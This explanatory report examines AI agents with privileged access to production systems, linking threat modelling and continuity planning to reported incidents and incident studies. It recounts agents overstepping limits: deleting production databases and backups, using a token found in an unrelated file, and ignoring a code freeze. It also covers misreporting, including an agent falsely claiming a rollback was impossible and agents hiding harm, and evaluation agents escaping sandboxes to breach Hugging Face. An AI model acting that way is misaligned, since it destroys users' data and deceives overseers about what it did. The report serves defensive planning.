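# AI agents with privileged access to production systems: threat modelling and business continuity

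## What do privileged access, threat modelling and business continuity mean?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. Companies now connect these programs to their production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. Some also give the agent privileged access, which is permission to change or delete things that ordinary users cannot. With that access, an agent can restart a failed server overnight, but it can also delete the company's records. The founder of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, said a coding agent deleted its production database and the attached backups in one call, Computing reported in *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

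Threat modelling means studying a system to find out what could go wrong with it, usually before anything has. Business continuity planning means working out how an organisation keeps running once something has gone wrong. Both were developed before AI agents existed, to deal with problems such as burglary, floods, broken disks and mistakes by tired administrators, and it is not obvious where an agent fits among these.

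### How an agent acts on a live system

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it turns some of that text into action, and the main vendors build that program in much the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program puts the user's task into a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The program runs any requested tool call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a response with no tool call.

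Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives an example in its developer documentation in which a model is asked to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first requests a test run, which turns up three failures. It then requests the contents of two files, and in its third response it requests an edit and another test run, which passes. Its fourth response reports the fix in plain text, and the loop ends. A larger job can chain dozens of tool calls. The operator's settings, chosen beforehand, determine whether a person sees any of these calls before they run. A confirmation is a step in which a person must approve an action before it runs.

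The loop works the same way on a live system. Suppose an engineer tells the agent that the orders service has run out of disk space and asks it to fix the problem. The model requests a list of storage volumes. A tool sends that request to the cloud provider with a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves the right to act. The provider returns the list, the program adds it to the prompt, and the model picks the next command. That command might enlarge a volume or delete one that looks unused, and the tool would send either command with the same credential.

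### Why the credential decides what is possible

The cloud provider in that example receives a command and a credential, not the engineer's instruction, and it checks the credential. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database, runs an operation when an authenticated caller requests it. Automated deployment scripts have long relied on this. An agent that presents a valid token gets the same result as a script, whatever reasoning led to the call.

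Microsoft's SRE Agent, a product for investigating and repairing faults on the Azure cloud, shows the same rule protecting the company. By default, the agent has "Reader" access, which lets it look at systems but not change them. A Reader-level agent cannot restart a service by itself, however a user words the request. According to Microsoft, an administrator has to authorise the action with their own credentials, and the agent goes back to its own identity afterwards. A customer who has come to trust the agent can raise it to "Privileged", which lets it carry out approved actions such as restarts directly.

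Instructions in the prompt do have some effect. Anthropic draws the line clearly for Claude Code, its coding agent: instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the surrounding program enforces the permission rules. So "do not delete anything" may make a deletion request less likely, and a read-only credential makes the request fail. Instructions can also wear off. When a session grows too long for the model to process, the program replaces the older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this. An engineer who typed "leave the billing database alone" at nine o'clock can't be sure that the sentence is still in the prompt at noon. (Anthropic's remedy is to keep lasting rules in a file that the program adds to every request.)

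Guidance by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, written jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a hypothetical company that sets up an agent to install software patches and gives it broad permission to write to the file system. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it applies the patch and deletes the logs, even though the employee had no permission to delete them.

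People can easily underestimate which credentials an agent has. The University of Vermont tells its staff in *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* that the program has no file restrictions by default, so once a user approves a prompt, it can reach authentication keys stored on the computer, even if nobody meant to share them. Many agents run their commands inside a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network, but those limits may be incomplete. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only the command-line tool that comes with the product, so tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

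Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything an agent could damage with the credentials it holds or could find. Its size depends on the scope of each credential. Railway, for example, issues tokens that cover a customer's whole account, one workspace within it, or a single project. A command to delete a database will succeed with an account-wide token but fail with a token for a different project.

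### Production, staging and the point of no return

Engineers usually keep a second copy of a system, called staging, where they test changes before releasing them to customers. Deleting the staging database may waste an afternoon, but deleting the production database may destroy the business. The two commands can be identical except for an identifier, a string of letters and digits that specifies which database to remove. Abdelwahab observes that a person knows what "production" and "staging" mean even where the programming interface treats them alike, and that an agent often lacks this knowledge or has it wrong. If the agent's credential works in both environments, labelling one of them "staging" does not prevent the agent from deleting the production database.

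Actions also differ in whether anyone can undo them, and the name of the command doesn't reliably show this. On Railway, for example, a customer who deleted a storage volume through the website used to have 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread from April, a Railway employee told a customer who wanted a deleted volume back that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made on the website. Agents mostly work through the programming interface, so they were most likely to use the route without an undo. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway has since extended the delay to both routes.

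Reversibility is a matter of degree. Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data, although its interface gave PocketOS no way to do so. In planning, it is safer to count an action as reversible only if the company can reverse it itself, in a known time, without relying on anyone else's goodwill. A destructive permission is one that can be used to remove data or service, sometimes beyond recovery. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises operators to sort an agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match.

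### Threat modelling

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles that a group of practitioners and researchers began in 2020, defines threat modelling as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". The representation is often a diagram of where data flows. The method comes down to four questions, which Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* traces to a book by Adam Shostack. In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) has the team ask what it is working on, what could go wrong, how to deal with each problem, and whether it did a good job. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, the last question is whether the team did a "good enough" job, which is probably a more realistic standard.

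For the disk-space agent described earlier, the team answers the first question by drawing the agent, its tools, the credential, the cloud account behind the credential and the databases in that account. For the second, the team lists what might go wrong. The model might pick the wrong volume. Somebody might plant instructions in a log file that the agent reads, and the agent might follow them as if the engineer had typed them (this is prompt injection). The token might also cover the backups. For the third question, the team decides how to respond to each item, perhaps with a narrower token for one and a confirmation step for another, and it may simply accept some of the risks. For the fourth, the team checks its work, for example by attempting a harmless deletion in staging with the agent's own credential to see whether it fails.

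The team will have to do threat modelling more than once. *Threat modeling in practice*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, points out that every choice of technology brings new threats. Connecting an agent to an existing system is such a choice, even if nobody changes the system's own code.

*The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, from Shostack + Associates, defines a "threat" as an action that can cause harm, but some groups within security use the word for the person or group behind the action, the threat actor. Under the first definition, an agent's accidental deletion of the wrong volume while trying to free up disk space is a threat. Under the second, a team may never consider it, because there is no attacker. Ordinary practice leans towards attackers. OWASP describes sessions in which development teams try to think of ways to subvert their own system,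 a description that doesn't cover a well-meant deletion.

Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, avoids the difficulty by advising companies to judge an agent's actions separately from its intent, since an agent can destroy data and still complete its task. It recommends that a company first model threats from the agent's privileges and capabilities, then evaluate the risks, then decide how to reduce them. This gives a team a starting point but does not settle how to classify the agent.

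### Business continuity planning

Continuity planners, by contrast, start with the loss. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) is the standard American guide for government agencies, and private companies may also follow it. It describes a business continuity plan as a plan for sustaining an organisation's processes, such as payroll and customer service, during and after a disruption.

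Such plans are based on a business impact analysis, in which the planner works out how much damage each loss of service would do and how fast someone must repair it. The planner first lists the business processes that a system supports and establishes how long each could stop before the damage became unacceptable. The planner then lists the people, premises, equipment, software and data files needed to resume them, and finally uses this information to set an order of recovery. In the guide's invented example, invoice processing can stop for 72 hours, with more than 1,000 staff affected, while report preparation can stop for only 30 hours, because the press would start to notice.

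Those limits are the maximum tolerable downtime of each process. Planners then set two targets for the systems and data underneath:

- The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest a service may be down. With an RTO of four hours, a booking system that fails at noon must be running again by four o'clock.
- The recovery point objective (RPO) is the largest stretch of recent data, measured in time, that the business may lose. With an RPO of one hour, the restored booking system must contain every booking made up to eleven.

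The RTO normally has to be shorter than the tolerable downtime, because a system that is back up may still have a backlog of work to redo. Swanson and colleagues count the reprocessing time on top of the RTO, so the constraint is

RTO + reprocessing time ≤ maximum tolerable downtime.

If invoices can wait 72 hours and staff would need 12 hours to re-enter the missing ones, the invoicing system must be back within 60 hours. The RPO measures lost data and is not part of this sum, although losing more data tends to mean more to re-enter. Tighter targets cost more. Simple tape backups may be enough for a company that can wait a few days, but one that cannot wait at all has to pay for a second system that mirrors the first.

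### Two disciplines in two places

The guides mostly address threat modelling and continuity planning to different people. The Threat Modeling Manifesto recommends threat modelling to every reader, but the more practical advice is for people close to the technology. OWASP describes development teams doing it, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends it to the vendors and operators who deploy agents. Continuity planning goes to somebody responsible for the business processes. Swanson and colleagues tell that person to coordinate with the owners of the information systems, so that the plan's requirements match what the systems can do, which suggests that different people usually do the two jobs. It is harder to know how closely companies follow this division. In a ten-person startup, one engineer may do both jobs, or nobody may do either.

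The split does little harm when the cause of a disruption is easy to classify. In the 2010 guide, a disaster recovery plan covers major disruptions, usually physical ones, that force a move to another site. A cyber incident response plan covers attacks, such as viruses and unauthorised access. An agent that deletes the orders database with a valid token fits neither description, because it has caused no physical damage and used access it had been given. The guide's third plan, for recovering a single information system after a disruption, would apply. But it works only if somebody has considered this particular loss in advance, including the possibility that the backups are deleted too. The technical team may know what the token can reach but not what a day without orders would cost, while the continuity planner is likely to know the cost but not what the token can reach.

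Cisco Talos also treats these two concerns separately in its checklist for companies that delegate work to an agent. One item covers whether the company has assessed the business risk of the agent's possible actions, and another covers whether the agent has guardrails against malicious or disruptive ones. A company could address either item properly without addressing the other. An agent that can delete the business's data could go into the threat model as an actor, into the continuity plan as a component that sometimes fails, or into both as something like a well-meaning employee who makes mistakes. The choice affects which safeguards the company buys and which losses it practises responding to.

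## What happened when agents with destructive permissions failed?

Most published accounts of an agent destroying data come from the person who lost the data or from a company whose product was involved, and each has a reason to blame someone else. The deletion is usually easy to confirm, but the cause is harder to establish. The cause matters more to a planner, because an over-broad token calls for a different response than a model that ignored an instruction. It helps to separate the facts the parties agree on from each party's explanation.

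### PocketOS, April 2026

The deletion of production data at PocketOS, a car rental software company, left an unusually full public record because the company and its cloud provider each published a long account. It happened on Friday 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote about it some 30 hours later, before anyone had recovered the data. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, according to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

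Nobody had given the agent a production credential for this task, but it could read other files on the developer's machine, one of which contained a Railway token. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. Because it was account-wide, it could also delete any storage volume in the account. Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew this, and that they would never have stored the token if they had.

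When the agent hit a credential mismatch, it searched for a token, found the one for domains and sent Railway a request to delete a volume, apparently to clear the fault. The volume held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's programming interface did not require confirmation. The agent's standing instructions included a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. As the agent later quoted it, the rule was about git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code, so read literally it may not have covered storage volumes.

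PocketOS lost its live database and, as far as Crane could see, every backup attached to it. Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume also deletes that volume's backups. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had signed up recently were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

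On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and both he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it took 30 minutes, as Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Those 30 minutes run from when Cooper and Crane made contact. PocketOS was without its current data for about two days after the deletion on Friday afternoon, and this longer period is the one to compare with a recovery time objective. Early reports that treated the loss as permanent are now out of date, including Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), which called the destruction irretrievable and mentioned only the three-month-old copy.

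The recovery seems to have been complete. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the customer is back with all its data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Railway restored the data "apparently in full". Crane thanked Railway and has not been reported as disputing this. So the lasting harm was two days of disruption, a lot of manual work, and probably the task of merging the recovered records with the data staff had re-entered in the meantime.

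It is less clear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab describes both backups that customers set up and off-site "disaster backups" that Railway keeps for every customer in case a data centre fails. He adds that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the interface, which suggests that they still existed. Cooper said only that his team had restored PocketOS's backups. Either way, Crane was wrong when he wrote on Saturday that the backups were gone, but he had no way to know that. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee also treated a volume as permanently lost after it was deleted eleven days before PocketOS's.

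A later customer relied on the PocketOS precedent to ask Railway for the same off-site copy, without success, after someone ran a command that removed all the tables in a production database. A reply in docrocket-mad's thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, explained that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume. Here, a valid command had removed the tables while the database was still running, and Railway could not reverse such commands unless the customer had made backups. The customer did not say whether an agent ran the command, but an agent with a database password can cause this kind of loss as easily as the loss of a whole volume.

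The parties disagree about the cause of the PocketOS deletion, though less than their language suggests. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a fully permissioned token and used an old route into Railway's system that lacked the delay on deletions. Crane blamed both of his vendors and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they were built into its architecture. He wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Those tokens limit where a caller can act but not what it can do there, which is the limit Crane wanted. A token confined to staging would have prevented this deletion. But Crane needed a token for managing domains, presumably those of his live service, and a narrower token that worked in production might still have been able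 to delete the production volume.

The agent's own explanation made the story famous. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent produced a list of rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this as a confession, but it is weaker evidence than that. A language model asked to account for an error will generate a plausible account from the conversation, whether or not that account matches the process that led to the error. The logged request and the token show what the agent did. The claim about guessing may be right, but nobody has confirmed it independently.

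Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway published its explanation. Crane kept using agents. He told ABC News that he would use AI every day and that he had thought he was protected.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Nine months earlier, an agent deleted a production database that its user had expressly told it to leave alone. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a browser-based platform for writing and hosting software. He had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody alters the software. The agent still had working credentials for the production database because development and the live site shared one database. Reports of the incident name that shared database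 as the cause, according to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026).

During the freeze, the agent ran commands that wiped the production data. Lemkin said he lost records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that Replit could not roll the database back. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the records by hand while a good copy was available.

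Replit accepted responsibility for the deletion. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. This remedy suggests that the shared database was a cause. Lemkin put more weight on the agent ignoring the freeze and falsely reporting what it had done. Both explanations can be true, because declaring a freeze did not change what the agent's credentials allowed it to do.

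Wang and colleagues describe a different case, in which a user told OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, only to suggest which emails to delete. The instruction dropped out of the long conversation, and the agent then deleted more than 200 emails. Crane's list of earlier failures at Cursor includes a case from December 2025 in which a user told the agent to run nothing, and the agent acknowledged the order but ran more commands. Crane says that a member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to stop the agent from acting. These cases would need different repairs, but a planner who reads only that "the agent ignored instructions" could not tell them apart.

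### DataTalks.Club, early 2026

The agent at DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free online courses on data engineering, used Terraform, a tool for creating and removing whole systems. Terraform builds cloud infrastructure from a written description and lists everything it manages in a "state file". The command "terraform destroy" removes everything on that list.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the community, has described what happened. He was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud and had decided to let the two sites share infrastructure. He ran Terraform on a new computer that did not have the state file, which lists the infrastructure Terraform manages, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. He then supplied an archive from his old computer that contained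 the original state file. Claude Code unpacked the archive and ran the destroy command, which applied to the live DataTalks.Club system because that was what the state file listed.

The agent had Grigorev's own access to the cloud account and used it to delete the database, the servers and the network that connected them. The database's automatic snapshots were also deleted. Grigorev paid for a higher tier of support from Amazon, whose staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own console. The database, which held 1.9 million rows of students' answers in one table alone, was restored after about a day.

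Grigorev blamed himself for leaving too much to the agent and for letting it run Terraform commands without a proper review. Wang and colleagues classify the case as "wrong target", their label for an action on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount. The label fits because removing the duplicates was a legitimate task, and the command would have done this cleanly if the state file had listed only the duplicates. As at PocketOS, the customer's own backups disappeared along with the data, and the provider had a copy that the customer did not know about.

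### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud division had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a live system in December 2025. The agent worked with the permissions of the engineer using it. It chose to delete and recreate the environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption to a service that customers use to examine their cloud spending.

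Amazon disputed the newspaper's emphasis. It said the interruption was an extremely limited event that affected a single service in part of mainland China, and blamed user error. Amazon said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

The two accounts do not conflict on what happened. The newspaper's sources described the command the agent chose, and Amazon described why the command went through. Amazon's explanation is reasonable, since a narrower permission would have stopped the deletion. But its comparison with a manual change leaves out part of the cause, because an engineer with the same permissions might not have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the explanation, because it sells Kiro. It later made review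 by a second person compulsory for access to production.

### The GPT-5.6 deletions, July 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. Shortly afterwards, the investor Matt Shumer said that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted almost every file on his Mac. A few days later, a software engineer, Bruno Lemos, said it had deleted his entire production database. Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare* reports that Lemos had at first defended the model to colleagues, attributing Shumer's loss to permissions that were too broad.

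OpenAI found that the deletions had mainly occurred when users ran Codex without a sandbox in full-access mode, which lets the agent do nearly anything on the computer that its user can. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex engineering team, traced the error to HOME, a setting that tells programs where a user's personal folder is. The model tried to point HOME at a temporary folder and sometimes deleted the real personal folder by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that OpenAI called it an "honest mistake" and said there had been only a handful of cases.

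This accounts for Shumer's loss better than for Lemos's. Deleting a personal folder would empty most of a laptop, but a company's production database is not normally stored in such a folder. Lemos said the same thing had happened to him, but he may have meant the unexpected deletion rather than the mechanism. The folder could also have contained the database, or the agent could have used a password it found there to access the database. OpenAI gave only a general explanation, so it is unclear which of these happened.

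The developers who complained said their files were irreversibly deleted. OpenAI accepted that the deletions should not have happened, even in full-access mode. It said it would revise its documentation, steer users towards safer settings and add safeguards, and it promised a post-mortem within days. OpenAI had recorded this kind of destructive behaviour before release, in the document it published with the model. Sottiaux's account fits the idea of a faulty component better than most explanations in these cases, because it identifies a specific operation that fails in a specific way under a known setting.

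### Newer models

Such incidents are still reported with newer models. On 30 July 2026 a Russian security news site described a developer whose agent, running Claude Opus 5, mistook the production database for the test one and destroyed it, apparently during a database migration. The developer had placed no limits on the agent's rights. The article's title, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), quotes the agent as saying that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. Unlike Replit's agent a year earlier, this one reported the deletion accurately, which presumably helped the developer respond sooner, but backups restored only part of the data.

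*Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a complaint by the user lasertiger on the public bug tracker for Codex, concerns a still newer model, GPT-6 Sol. The user says the agent was told to reboot a server and instead wrecked systemd, the program that starts and supervises everything else on most Linux servers, along with the containers in which the applications ran. They put the cost at more than $10,000. If this one customer's unverified claim is accurate, the gap between the task and the damage was wider than at PocketOS, because rebooting a server is a single, familiar command.

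### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cyber evaluations, which test how well models can attack computer systems, with tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No one had given them any access to the company, and no one lost a database. Wang and colleagues summarise the incident using reports from the companies and from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that read the agents' messages.

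Some of the agents had been given an impossible task. One of them opened a message board that nobody had assigned to them and asked for help. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported that an autonomous system had reached internal datasets and service credentials and had moved into several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend.

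No person directed the attack, and the agents were still working on their evaluations. This was not a typical failure of an agent in a company's operations team, since OpenAI had assigned these agents to attack systems. But it does show that an agent can reach more than its account's permissions suggest. Hundreds of agents left their assigned scope together, whereas the PocketOS case involved one agent that picked up a stray token. The victim, Hugging Face, was a third party, so it could not have foreseen the attack by reviewing the agents' permissions. Recovery also differs, because a company can restore deleted data from a copy but cannot make exposed information secret again. It has to replace the exposed credentials and work out what the intruder saw.

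### The Swedish television season, October 2026

In October 2026 the production company Mastiff lost an entire edited season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, about five weeks before its premiere. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the finished episodes. Several hundred days of work were lost, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed the loss and postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

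The explanation changed several times within a day. TV4's press officer spoke of a technical fault, and the channel at first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* reports that TV4's own news desk nevertheless repeated Aftonbladet's claim. The programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent acting on its own was responsible, and said the main problem was that Mastiff's backups had not worked. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* sets out the sequence.

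The claim spread further than the correction. On 15 October, the headline on the American technology site Tom's Hardware was still *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, although the article's text gives TV4's finding. A reader who saw only the headline would have taken the incident for another case of a rogue agent.

TV4's finding is the better supported of the two, because the broadcaster is named and could question the people involved. It is not conclusive, because TV4 reached it within hours and has an interest in how its productions look. Lindqvist's first denial concerned an agent acting on its own, and she said in the same statement that most production companies now use AI. An employee who ran an AI tool with too much access could also count as "the human factor", much as Amazon counted the Kiro interruption as user error. For a continuity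 planner, the loss is much the same whoever or whatever caused the deletion, because the backup failed, the raw footage survived, and Mastiff has to edit the season again.

The PocketOS reports contained similar errors. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) said that the agent had misread a command to clean up unused resources. Crane's post contains no such command, and the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything. A badly worded command would shift much of the blame to the user. Leib's report for ABC describes Cursor as Railway's product, but they are separate companies, and Crane blamed them for separate failures.

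Wang and colleagues give some idea of how common such errors are. They collected 253 reports of agent incidents from 2025 and 2026 and had language models check each against the most detailed source available, such as a company's post-mortem or the victim's account. A person decided the cases that no model could confirm. They confirmed 168 reports as recorded and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two, including the report of the Swedish season, conflicted with their sources.

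An early report that an agent caused some harm is usually right about the event, though its details need correcting about three times in ten. There is less reason to trust it on who was to blame, because the most detailed source is often the vendor or the victim, and in the PocketOS and Kiro cases those parties had something to defend. A company that keeps its own record of what its agents did, with which credential and on whose instruction, would not have to depend on either party's account.

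### Permissions, losses and recovery

Recovery times run from the harmful step until the data or service was back.

| Case | Access the agent used | Loss | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Credentials for a database shared by development and production | Records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies | Restored by rollback once Lemkin tried it |
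| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | An engineer's permissions, broader than expected | One cloud service in part of mainland China | 13 hours |
| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | The owner's cloud account, through Terraform | Database, servers, network and visible snapshots | About a day, with Amazon's help |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | An account-wide token found in an unrelated file | Production database, with backups apparently gone | About two days, with Railway's help |
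| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Full-access mode without a sandbox (OpenAI's general finding) | Shumer's files; Lemos's production database | None; users called the deletions irreversible |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Unrestricted rights | A production database | Partial, from backups |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | None granted | Exposure of internal datasets and credentials | Exposure cannot be reversed |
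| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 (agent's role denied) | Server access, according to anonymous sources | A finished television season | Months; premiere moved to 2027 |

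## How often do agents cause such damage, and why?

The cases above became public because a customer complained, a journalist heard about them or a company had to explain itself. They prove that such damage happens, but a planner also needs to know how likely it is and what causes it. Researchers have collected several hundred similar reports, and one group has rebuilt incidents to test their causes. The results reveal much more about severity and cause than about frequency.

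### What incident counts can show

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, for events involving AI agents. After merging duplicates, it had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. In 92 of these, something went wrong without an attack on the system, and in 87 of those somebody suffered a real consequence.

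The registry probably omits most harmless agent failures, because people report a deleted database but seldom report a deletion that a permission check stopped. The 95% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often agent failures do harm. Only 38 of the 92 records concern a generative AI system that took the harmful action itself, and 34 of those 38 involved real harm. Most of the other 54 seem to concern physical machines, which the registry also covers.

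Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry's counts cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail, because they depend on who publishes. Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 40% when the ten most prolific sources are excluded. The most prolific source is an independent research site.

Autonomy may raise the risk of real harm, but the registry's records aren't enough to tell whether it does. Real harm appears in 8% of the records of assistants and 54% of the records of fully autonomous systems, but the two groups contain different kinds of record. Most records of assistants describe weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated, while more than half the records of autonomous systems describe real events. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry for this difference, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45%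 for fully autonomous systems.

The registry also has a field for the access that the agent's tools had, but the entry is "unknown" in all 487 records, so nobody can use the registry to compare agents that had destructive permissions with agents that did not. For 390 records, the sources do not mention whether any control held. The authors disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which gives it an interest in agents looking dangerous, but they refuse to derive a failure rate, which runs against that interest.

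Wang and colleagues used their own catalogue to measure how often an attacker is involved when an agent does damage. After checking the 253 reports, they kept 199 in which the harm came from an action the agent chose. In 72 of these, real users or companies were harmed. Attackers were behind only ten of the 72, or about one in seven, and only two of the 72 were prompt injections. Published security research alone would give a different impression, because another 89 of the reports were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, and all but one of those involved an adversary. Language models assigned these labels, and another model that relabelled the 72 cases without seeing the first labels agreed about the attacker in 66 of them.

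Data loss was the most common harm, occurring in 32 of the 72 cases. In 23 cases the harm occurred because the agent acted on the wrong target, as at DataTalks.Club. In 21 cases the cause was what Wang and colleagues call "unchecked authority", meaning that the agent took a high-impact step that a human process would have confirmed or limited first.

The catalogue contains 67 incidents with coding agents and only two with agents for cloud operations. Most of the evidence therefore concerns coding assistants that could reach a live system, and very little concerns agents that companies deploy to run their servers. Perhaps few companies use operations agents yet, or companies restrict them better or don't disclose their failures.

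Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Companies were probably running far more agents by then, and journalists had learned to look for such stories, so the rise does not mean that individual agents became more dangerous. METR keeps a smaller collection, in which it has scored 44 agent incidents for overreach and deception, as Wang and colleagues note. Neither collection has a denominator, such as the number of agents in use, so neither can give an incident rate.

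### How severe the damage is

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined 16,586 entries from the public bug trackers of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which entries described a safety failure, then people read the 789 they selected and confirmed 547. Of these, 326 (60%) were rated high or critical on a five-point severity scale. High means damage repairable only with a lot of manual work, and critical, the rating given to 150 failures, means immediate and irreversible harm. In 134 cases the agent had deleted data, code or system files without authorisation, and in 170 users lost data.

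In one of these cases, which resembles PocketOS, a user asked an agent to debug a service that was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the user's machine for credentials, found secrets in a configuration file and sent them in a request, which left them in an outside service's logs. Another agent set up an expensive database for a small set of development data, and the user found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. This loss came from the same kind of permission, but a count of deletions would not include it.

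Bug fixing and configuration account for more than 65% of the failures. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk grows with an agent's freedom to change things. This is plausible, but the figure may partly reflect how often developers ask coding agents to fix bugs, and they acknowledge that they cannot calculate a failure probability for any task. The severity ratings support their conclusion a little better. About two thirds of the failures in bug fixing and configuration were high or critical, compared with less than half of those in optimisation and documentation. However, users may not bother to report minor faults, which could skew these proportions.

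A severity score matters less to a continuity planner than whether the data came back. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, looked at this for 207 incidents and demonstrated exploits in which coding agents misused a file system. Where the outcome was known:

- 31% were easy to recover from, for example by restoring a file from version control.
- 29% took substantial effort, such as rebuilding from backups.
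- 17% ended in partial loss, typically of recent work that nobody had saved elsewhere.
- 23% ended in total loss.

So 40% were wholly or partly unrecoverable. This figure comes mostly from developers' own computers, which often have no backup. A production database with automatic backups might be easier to recover, although the backups at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club seemed to disappear with the data. The 207 cases also include leaked passwords, which a backup can't fix.

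In 42% of the cases Zhong and colleagues studied, the harm reached beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or secrets. Agents sometimes need access to files outside that folder because programs keep their settings there.

The agent usually did not report the harm either. Where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. Under controlled conditions, Wang and colleagues found that the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, users noticed the harm at once 83% of the time, and later or not at all in the rest. A company that waits for the agent to report a deletion may lose hours before it begins to recover.

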